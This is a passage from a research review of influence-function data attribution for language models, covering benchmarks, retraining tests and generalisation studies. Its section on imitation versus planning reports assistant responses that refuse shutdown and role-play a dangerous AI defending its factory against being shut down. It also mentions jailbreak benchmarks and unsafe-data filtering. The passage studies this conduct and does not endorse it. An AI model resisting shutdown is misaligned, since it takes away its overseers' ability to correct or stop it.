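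Their second reason, uncertain convergence, does apply to EK-FAC. During fine-tuning, the accuracy of DataInf and the dot product rose and fell together, while hidden states stayed accurate. EK-FAC also uses gradients from one checkpoint, so its scores depend on which checkpoint the researcher chooses, even though the PBRF removes the formal requirement that training reach a minimum.

In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024) reduce this dependence by averaging gradient dot products over the epochs of fine-tuning and subtracting the score computed on the model before fine-tuning. Their method traced hallucinated answers to training examples better than TracIn, TRAK and BM25 did. This suggests that some of the error can be corrected, although the test also used labelled examples rather than retraining.

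The third reason is that parameter changes may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on harmless or harmful data moved its parameters the same distance, 0.13, but harmful prompts succeeded 0.5% of the time after the harmless data and 91% after the harmful data. However, the parameters did reflect the difference between the datasets, because they moved in different directions. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, about what two perpendicular movements of 0.13 would produce. An influence score depends on direction as well as distance, because it multiplies the movement by the query's gradient.

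A narrower version of this objection applies to every gradient method, including EK-FAC. A query's log-probability describes one chosen text, while a success rate depends on everything the model might write, so one can change without a similar change in the other.

### DATE-LM: three practical uses

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) included EK-FAC in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark built around three uses of attribution. They chose practical tasks partly to avoid the retraining needed to compute an LDS.

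The first use is selecting training data. For pretraining, each method selected 100,000 of a million web passages, and a 1-billion-parameter model was then trained on them for 200 steps from an early or a later checkpoint. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks and total computation relative to random selection.

| Method | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
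| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1× |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1× |
| Hidden states | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3× |
| Gradient cosine | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11× |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13× |
| Educational-value classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07× |

MATES trains a small model to predict how much one training step on a passage would help. Repeating a run with another seed changed the average by up to 0.1, so BM25 and the gradient cosine are too close to tell apart at either checkpoint. A classifier that only judges whether a passage is educational tied for first at the early checkpoint and came first at the later one.

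Each method chose 10,000 of 200,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The gradient cosine and LESS both scored below the average of three random selections on all three target benchmarks. A weighted version of hidden-state similarity did best on two of them. It scored 62.4 on MMLU, compared with 60.2 for random selection, and 66.9 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 65.6. No method clearly beat random selection on the third benchmark, a set of school maths problems.

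The second use is finding a small number of unsafe examples (fewer than 100) mixed in with 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a harder version, Jiao and colleagues also added examples in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, with the result for the harder version after the slash.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
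|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.672 / 0.498 | 0.759 / 0.597 | 0.989 / 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.704 / 0.515 | 0.695 / 0.481 | 0.627 / 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.584 / 0.466 | 0.686 / 0.510 | 0.567 / 0.442 |
| EK-FAC | 0.571 / 0.313 | 0.609 / 0.334 | – |
| DataInf | 0.563 / 0.328 | 0.552 / 0.304 | – |
| Gradient dot product | 0.522 / 0.326 | 0.550 / 0.302 | 0.371 / 0.234 |

Hidden states did best in four of the six comparisons and LESS in the other two. EK-FAC did only slightly better than a dot product, so a better approximation of the inverse Hessian doesn't help influence functions much on this kind of task. WildGuard, a safety classifier that doesn't use the model under study, scored 0.827 and 0.817. The added refusals barely affected it, but they made every attribution method less accurate because refusals resemble unsafe examples in topic and style.

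Attribution did better when tested by retraining. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained the models, which improved safety more than strong baselines did. The examples that best match a label are therefore not always the ones whose removal helps most.

For the third use, factual attribution, they replaced names in the training facts, such as Microsoft with Google, so that shared words would be less helpful. The share of supporting examples in the top 50 was:

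| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Hidden states | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | – |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |

Gradient methods had a general advantage only on this one of the three uses, and the advantage disappeared on the largest model, where comparing hidden states worked as well as the gradient cosine. EK-FAC had the highest mean reciprocal rank on Llama-3.2-1B, at 0.881, so it often ranked one supporting example near the top, but it missed many others.

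### Comparing methods by retraining

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods directly against retraining in *Bergson*, their paper on the open-source attribution library of the same name from the research group EleutherAI. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times, and measured how well each method's scores correlated with the retraining results over 50 queries.

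| Method | LDS (rank correlation) | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 |

Methods that follow the training run more closely predict the results of retraining better. TrackStar was also at a disadvantage because it compressed its gradients, while EK-FAC used them at full size.

Random noise can't explain the other methods' low scores, because no method could have reached MAGIC's 0.98 if the retrained outputs had varied unpredictably. But some effects in this test depend on the particular order of the data, and EK-FAC doesn't try to predict those. EK-FAC's LDS of 0.257 corresponds to less than 7% of the variance in the ranks. Liu and colleagues found a much higher correlation for EK-FAC on GPT-2, but with a far shorter training run.

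Quirke and colleagues also tested MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on text related to biosecurity. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retraining raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. High scores can therefore identify text that affects the loss even in a fairly large model, at least when the scores come from differentiating the actual fine-tuning run.

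### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, published in September 2026, tests EK-FAC on a broader behaviour, that of declining to answer unanswerable questions. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on 64,000 instruction examples. They scored each example by its influence on 300 responses that declined to answer, then selected the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring.

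The researchers retrained each model after deleting a selected set of examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their responses with refusals or agreements to comply. They kept the order of the data fixed and made the same changes to random examples for comparison.

Deleting and upweighting examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to what the scores predicted. Changing the weights further, or selecting 800 or 3,200 examples instead, didn't produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting responses had much larger effects. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer after the researchers rewrote responses as refusals to answer.

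| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the highest-scoring examples raised the rate by 4 to 15 percentage points more than rewriting random examples did, and rewriting the lowest-scoring ones raised it by 2 to 16 points more. The models also declined some answerable questions, but they showed no clear additional loss on benchmarks of general ability.

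The researchers found the same contrast when they studied OLMo2-7B's refusals of harmful requests. The next table gives scores on two safety benchmarks, where higher is safer. The unmodified model scored 0.792 on WildJailbreak and 0.841 on HarmBench.

| Change | WildJailbreak: highest / lowest / random | HarmBench: highest / lowest / random |
|---|---|---|
| Double the weight | 0.779 / 0.784 / 0.793 | 0.816 / 0.863 / 0.853 |
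| Delete | 0.784 / 0.784 / 0.763 | 0.825 / 0.825 / 0.806 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.880 / 0.831 / 0.795 | 0.859 / 0.838 / 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.334 / 0.471 / 0.346 | 0.416 / 0.584 / 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the highest-scoring examples should make the model safer, and deleting them should make it less safe. The lowest-scoring examples should have the opposite effects. Only three of the eight results went in the predicted direction. None of these changes exceeded 0.025, while deleting random examples lowered the safety scores by 0.029 and 0.035.

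Rewriting responses to comply lowered the HarmBench score by 0.425 when the examples were those with the highest influence scores, and by 0.210 when they were chosen at random. On WildJailbreak, however, rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as much as rewriting the highest-scoring ones. Choosing examples by influence therefore doesn't always add much, even when rewriting has a large effect.

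Rewriting responses teaches the model something new, so its success doesn't show that the original high-scoring responses taught the behaviour. It does show that EK-FAC found prompts where a different response would have a strong effect. For OLMo2-1B, the examples EK-FAC selected had larger lasting effects than those selected by TRAK, gradient similarity and several other methods. But ranking by the size of the score, ignoring its sign, worked about as well when the new responses declined to answer. The scores were thus better at finding relevant examples than at distinguishing those that encouraged the behaviour from those that discouraged it.

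### Behaviours spread over many examples

Removing high-scoring examples may also fail to change a behaviour because the model can learn it from the remaining data. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest by EK-FAC, activation-based methods or a language model judge. For nearly every behaviour except refusal, this worked no better than removing random examples.

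Removing a targeted 10% of the data didn't make the model validate feelings less often, even though only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern". Fine-tuning on only coding problems or only reasoning problems also brought out most of the behaviours, but not refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had these habits as part of an assistant-like character, and that many kinds of fine-tuning data can bring out that character.

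They also tried a case where the source of the harmful answers was known. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Then they used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Share of the risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
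| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |

Removing training examples could eliminate the behaviour here, but EK-FAC did little better than chance. The activation-based method removed slightly fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but still halved the rate of harmful answers, so it matters which risky examples remain. EK-FAC may therefore have done poorly on the other behaviours because it ranked examples badly, because no small set of examples explains those behaviours, or both.

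Even perfect leave-one-out scores can miss the effect of removing a group, as they do with duplicated documents. Quirke and colleagues state the assumption behind most methods, which is that the effect of removing a set is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each member alone. Suppose m examples support a behaviour, and the model shows it with probability 1 − 0.5ᵐ. With ten examples, removing one lowers the probability by about 0.001. Ten such effects add up to about 0.01, but removing all ten examples lowers the probability by 0.999.

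The sum of the individual effects can also be too large. If a model has to combine facts from two documents to answer a question, removing either one makes it unable to answer. If each removal has an effect of 1, the sum predicts an effect of 2 for removing both, but the true effect is still 1. Developers can't tell these cases apart from any ranking of single documents, so they have to test a group to learn the effect of removing it.

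### Predicting a distribution of retrained models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Because differences between runs can hide the effect of one example, even a method that predicts the average shift correctly may correlate poorly with individual runs. Their alternative, predicting the whole distribution of outputs, has three steps:

1. Train several models on the full dataset with different random seeds.
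2. Shift each model's parameters by the predicted effect of removing example z, which for an influence function is H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)/N.
3. Compare the outputs of the original and the shifted models.

The comparison can use the mean, the variance or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another. For two normal distributions, the squared distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

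Suppose a query's log-probability has a mean of −2.00 and a standard deviation of 0.10 across runs. Removing document A lowers the mean to −2.05 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Removing document B lowers the mean only to −2.01 but doubles the standard deviation to 0.20. Removing A changes the mean more, but the distance is larger for B (0.10, compared with 0.05 for A). The ordinary LDS is based on average outputs, so it would give a higher score to a method that ranks A first. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions of the LDS that use the other measures.

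Differentiating through a long training run provably leads to the influence function formula when training converges to a local minimum, apart from an extra term along flat directions of the loss. In a small regression task, this term was negligible, and the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The proof also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, a learning rate that shrinks in a particular way, and a training run that continues indefinitely. Language models usually train with Adam and stop early, so the result doesn't show that EK-FAC predicts the distribution of retrained language models.

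Noise is a good explanation for poor results on single examples. It is less convincing for the rewriting study, in which researchers changed 1,600 examples at once, and it can't explain the low scores in the Bergson comparison.

### Were influence functions ever meant to predict retraining?

Defenders of influence functions can reply that retraining is the wrong standard for judging the scores. Grosse and colleagues said their scores approximate an "infinitesimal version" of the retraining question, and they checked the scores against the PBRF. Deleting thousands of examples and training again is a much larger change than the PBRF covers, so a poor match with retraining doesn't show that the scores were computed incorrectly.

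The reply is a reasonable objection to the deletion experiments. It is weaker against the experiments that doubled the examples' weight, since influence functions describe the effect of changing an example's weight. Even those experiments don't test the PBRF directly, because the researchers changed the weights of many examples by a large amount and retrained from the start. A direct test would adjust the finished model slightly and measure whether it declines to answer more often. The reply also doesn't address the tests by Li and colleagues, which mostly measured whether the methods found examples of the right kind.

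But if we accept the reply, we can no longer read a high score in the most natural way, as meaning that the model would have behaved differently without the example. Someone deciding whether to remove a document, pay for it or blame it for a bad answer usually wants to know whether that is true. Neither agreement with the PBRF nor a convincing list of top-ranked documents can establish it. To support the claim for a language model, researchers need either a retraining experiment or a method that has already predicted the results of retraining well under similar conditions.

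## What have influence scores shown about how language models generalise?

Researchers have also used influence scores to study how models generalise, by reading the training text that ranks highest for a given response. Grosse and colleagues did this for pretraining data in 2023, as did a second group in 2024. Neither group pretrained a model again without its top-ranked text. Sindlinger and colleagues object that such studies only assumed influence functions work as intended. Two studies from 2026, on fine-tuning data and on very small models, did check their rankings by retraining.

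### Many small influences

Grosse and colleagues fitted several standard distributions to each query's 500 highest influence scores from a scan of just over 5 million sequences. A power law fitted best for most queries. Under a power law with exponent α, the share of sequences with influence above x is proportional to x^−(α−1). (The published formula has α in place of α − 1, but only α − 1 is consistent with the accompanying statements about infinite standard deviations.) For one query, a response in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, α was 2.28, so about 5% as many sequences pass a threshold ten times as high.

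A small share of the sequences has much of the influence. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. That 1% is still 50,000 of the 5 million sequences. Grosse and colleagues call the share of positive influence a very crude measure because it ignores negative scores. If many of the small scores are noise that would cancel out once negative scores were counted, the measure understates the concentration.

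"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" found that individual training sequences had small influence scores. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence would raise the completion's log-probability by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. For the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries plotted. The paper concludes that the model learned these completions from many examples together.

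This conclusion rests on the scores alone and covers only a sample of the corpus. If the power law continues to hold with α = 2.28, scanning ten times as many sequences would raise the highest score about sixfold, so a full search might find some sequences with scores above 1. The conclusion is also limited to the largest model. For the 810-million-parameter model, one published example has an influence of 2.57, enough to multiply the completion's probability by 13.

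### Does low influence rule out memorisation?

Scores for famous quotations show that a model can have memorised its answer even when no single training sequence has much influence on it. When the 52-billion-parameter model is given the opening words of *Anna Karenina*, the top-ranked sequence quotes the whole sentence, yet its influence is only 0.009, compared with 0.452 for the top sequence for the Gettysburg Address. The *Anna Karenina* sentence probably occurs many times in the training data, and the model already predicts it confidently, so one more copy would change little.

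The text of the top-ranked sequences is better evidence of memorisation. For six queries made from famous passages, the highest-ranked sequences always contained the exact passage, so the method can find clear cases of memorisation. Grosse and colleagues then examined many ordinary responses from the assistant, using the word-overlap filter, which makes copied text easier to find. They found no response that copied a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph.

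This makes direct copying an unlikely explanation for typical responses, though the model may have memorised text in subtler ways. The claim hasn't been tested by retraining, but it depends less on the accuracy of the scores than the other findings do, because a reader can see whether a passage is a copy.

### Larger models draw on related themes

The clearest trend was with model size. The most influential training sequences for the smallest model often had little in common with the query beyond a few shared words, while those for the largest model were usually about a related subject.

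| Query | Top text, 810 million parameters | Top text, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses to be shut down | A report on an Israeli coalition with "no right to continue existing" | Science fiction in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay |
| The assistant refuses to trade some harmlessness for helpfulness | A comment on parody containing "race to the bottom" | An article on designing the goals of an AI agent |
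| A joke account of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback, which the query mentions | A satire about Brexit in the Scottish islands |
| A maths problem about selling clips | A legal text about clips on a lift | A worked calculation of average numbers of friends |
| Binary search code with meaningless variable names | Text repeating the letters A, B and C | A binary search written in Java |
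| "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index" | An economics text naming the index | An economics text naming the index |

Grosse and colleagues selected these examples. They left out sequences they considered spurious, and for the largest model they show the second-ranked sequence for the maths problem and the third-ranked for the code. But the pattern also appears across larger sets of top-ranked sequences. For the shutdown query, all of the smallest model's top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with the query. For the Bieber query, the smallest model's top 50 all contained keywords such as "Nickelback", while the largest model's top 50 were satire, fake news and parody. Paid readers who summarised the top sequences for seven queries found most of the sequences relevant.

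In a more systematic test, Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and recomputed the influence scores. The English sequences' influence on the translated queries was negligible for the smallest model and grew steadily with model size.

Grosse and colleagues found that influential examples were often surface-level matches to the query for the 810-million-parameter model. The same was true of simple factual queries at every model size, where shared words are to be expected because the text states the fact. It was not true of the 52-billion-parameter model's results for role-play, maths, code or satire. Influence functions nonetheless have a reputation for finding only surface matches. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), for instance, write in *Concept Influence* that influential examples are often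 surface-level matches, though they cite other studies for this.

All of this evidence about model size comes from influence scores, without retraining any models. Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the PBRF on only the smallest of the four language models, so they can't rule out that the quality of the estimates also changes with size.

Averaged over 50 queries, influence was spread almost evenly across the layers of the largest model, but the pattern depended on the type of query. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for memorised quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for maths, code and translation. When Grosse and colleagues counted only the middle third of the layers, the most influential sequences for two queries were related to them by theme. Counting only the upper or lower third gave sequences that shared phrases with the queries. A method that uses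 only the last layer, as many earlier ones did, could therefore appear to find only surface matches.

### Reversing the order of a fact

Grosse and colleagues noticed that in the top sequences for "The first President of the United States was George Washington", a phrase like "first President of the United States" always came before the name. They tested this pattern with invented facts, which the model could not already know. One query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", in which only the name counted towards the score. They wrote training sequences stating the fact in different ways and computed the influence each would have.

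Rewording the sentence made little difference to its influence as long as the name came last. Putting the name first reduced the influence considerably. Deleting the presidency from the reversed sentence left the remaining influence unchanged, so that influence came from the name and not from the fact. A second invented fact, about the composition of a substance called gleem, gave the same pattern.

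Word order also affected influence in translation. For a query that translates English into Mandarin, a training sequence with the English first had an influence of 0.116. Reversing each pair reduced the influence to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. Grosse and colleagues describe the usual fall as at least tenfold, so the fall in this example is smaller than usual.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* suggests why training on a fact in one word order may not help a model recall it in the reverse order. A transformer processes the words it has already read from the lower layers upwards, but forms its detailed predictions in the upper layers. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" would therefore change how the lower layers represent the name and how the upper layers predict the office. To complete "The first President was",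 the model needs the lower layers to represent the office and the upper layers to predict the name. The layers don't share weights, so the update wouldn't carry over.

Grosse and colleagues warn that full training might teach the reversed fact in a way that influence functions don't capture, but separate training experiments suggest that it generally does not. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", and describes the influence results as complementary evidence. The reversal result is the best supported of the 2023 findings because training produced the failure that the scores predicted. However, the training experiments used other models and facts, so they support the general pattern rather than any particular score.

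### Imitation or planning?

Grosse and colleagues also looked at responses in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant played a dangerous AI. In one, it said its goal was to become superintelligent and acquire resources. In another, it planned to make paperclips until resources ran out and to defend the factory against attempts to shut it down. For the largest model, the most influential training sequences for both responses were almost entirely articles about the risks of powerful AI. Those for the separate shutdown query were mostly science fiction about machines that behave like people.

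This suggests that the model was imitating characters and ideas from its training data. If it had instead reasoned that survival would help it reach a goal, one might expect text about complex plans to rank highly, but none did. Grosse and colleagues consider this weak evidence against planning, because if the model had learned to plan from very many examples, each one might have too little influence to rank highly. No one has retrained the model without the science fiction to test whether its response would change.

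### Procedures for reasoning, documents for facts

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether models solve maths problems by retrieving answers they have seen. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) against 40 factual questions, 40 reasoning questions and 20 control questions. The reasoning questions required two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation. Each score covered the model's written steps as well as its answer.

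If a model uses a general procedure, the same documents should help with every question of that type. Ruis and colleagues correlated the scores of all 5 million documents between pairs of questions. They found positive correlations within most of the reasoning tasks, strongest for the 35-billion-parameter model's slope questions, and usually none between factual questions. The very small p-values they report are a poor guide to the strength of these correlations, since with 5 million documents a correlation of 0.0025 would be enough to produce them. The control questions are more informative because they looked like the reasoning questions but had the answer in the prompt, and their scores mostly did not correlate. Some of the correlation still seemed to come from the way the models laid out their steps.

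The top documents also contained the answers to factual questions more often than the answers to reasoning questions. For each question, Ruis and colleagues looked for the answer in the 500 highest-ranked documents. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, which was asked more obscure questions. For reasoning questions, they found a complete answer only twice with the smaller model, both times split between documents, and never with the larger.

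For arithmetic, a search of part of the sample found intermediate results for 13 of the 20 questions in documents outside the top 500, so the answers were available but ranked lower. For slopes and equations, the same search found only three intermediate results, so the answers may have been missing from the top documents because they were rare in the whole sample.

At least one document showing how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common among the top documents for reasoning as in the pretraining data. They were similarly over-represented among the documents with the most negative scores, so this doesn't show that more of them would improve reasoning.

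Individual documents also had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than to factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models draw on a broader set of documents when they reason. But for the larger model, the top documents held a slightly bigger share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. This may be noise, since the top document for the question with the most extreme result was unrelated to that question.

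Ruis and colleagues retrained models only to test EK-FAC on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading comprehension dataset, and on 10,000 from RACE, a multiple-choice dataset. Then they removed the highest-ranked examples and fine-tuned again, five times for each setting. The table shows the share of 50 validation questions the model then answered correctly.

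| Dataset | Examples removed | Random | TracIn | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| DROP | 2,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| RACE | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| RACE | 2,500 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Removing the examples that EK-FAC selected clearly lowered accuracy, a better result than in the deletion experiments on refusals described earlier. EK-FAC did only slightly better than TracIn, which here was a gradient dot product at one checkpoint. These experiments make the scores more credible in general, but the findings about procedures and facts still rest on scores alone. The 5 million documents are also only a sample, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents it missed, though they think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

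### Attributing an internal direction

A query normally consists of one particular text, which is an awkward way to ask about a general tendency such as flattery. Kowal and colleagues replace the text's log-probability with a measurement inside the model. Earlier research had found directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. If v is such a direction and a(z_q) is the model's activation vector at one layer as it processes the query, the new output is the dot product v·a(z_q), and the influence function becomes

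score(z_m, z_q) = −∇(v·a(z_q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m)

The rest of the calculation, including EK-FAC, is unchanged. The query still matters because the activation depends on it. Kowal and colleagues used as queries the fine-tuned model's responses that showed the trait most strongly.

Two approximations of Concept Influence need no gradients. Projection Difference measures how much further an example's training response lies along v than the response the model would have given by itself. Vector Filter measures only how far the training response lies along v. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not including the time to fit the curvature, while Projection Difference took 142 seconds and Vector Filter took 57.

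Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, in which half the examples contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong maths. Such data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They ranked the examples, then tested the ranking by retraining on different parts of it and having another language model rate how "evil" the responses were, from 0 to 100.

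Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced the trait, and training on only those examples increased it. For Qwen and insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report a rating of about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on the most influential part. Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions, but it outperformed the approximations less consistently. Projection Difference was best at reducing sycophancy in Qwen on two of the datasets, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the dataset of incorrect maths, which looks least like "evil" text.

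Vector Filter, the simplest method, worked best on a real dataset of conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a test of following instructions from 38 to 67, and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, but an "evil" rating of 0.8. Much of the benefit of filtering fine-tuning data may therefore come from choosing a good direction rather than from estimating influence. The retraining results confirm that the selected groups of examples affect behaviour, but they don't test the scores of single examples.

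### Tracing the data behind an attention head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, apply the same idea to a component of the model. They measure how well the component does its job and compute the influence function using only that component's parameters. Their main example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next.

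They scored all the data from the period of pretraining in which these heads form, using Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Then they repeated that period with the original settings and data order, but ignored the highest-scoring examples or added extra copies of them, changing at most 10% of the data. Ignoring these examples delayed the heads' formation, and repeating them sped it up. The same changes to random examples had little effect. This is direct evidence from pretraining that the scores identify data that affects a model's development.

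Many of the top examples were highly repetitive, including LaTeX, XML and strings of meaningless characters. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 top examples for the smallest Pythia model and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text raised the strength of the induction heads by 10% to 16% in the four models. For the 160-million-parameter model, text based on its own top examples raised it by only 2.6%, while text based on the smallest model's top examples raised it by 9.8%. The scores are therefore not a precise guide to which text will strengthen a given model's induction heads most.

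Influence in this experiment was heavy-tailed, with the top 10% of examples having up to half of the total. Yet no small set of examples was necessary for induction heads to form. High-scoring data changed how quickly the heads formed, but models trained without the highest-scoring data eventually developed heads of similar strength. The heads even continued to develop when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the examples for part of the run.

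The models' ability to use earlier text in a prompt rose and fell with the strength of their induction heads. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that the heads support that ability, though they accept that something else could explain both. For instance, repetitive training text might improve the ability directly. They also applied the method to OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but only inspected the top-ranked text and did not retrain the models.
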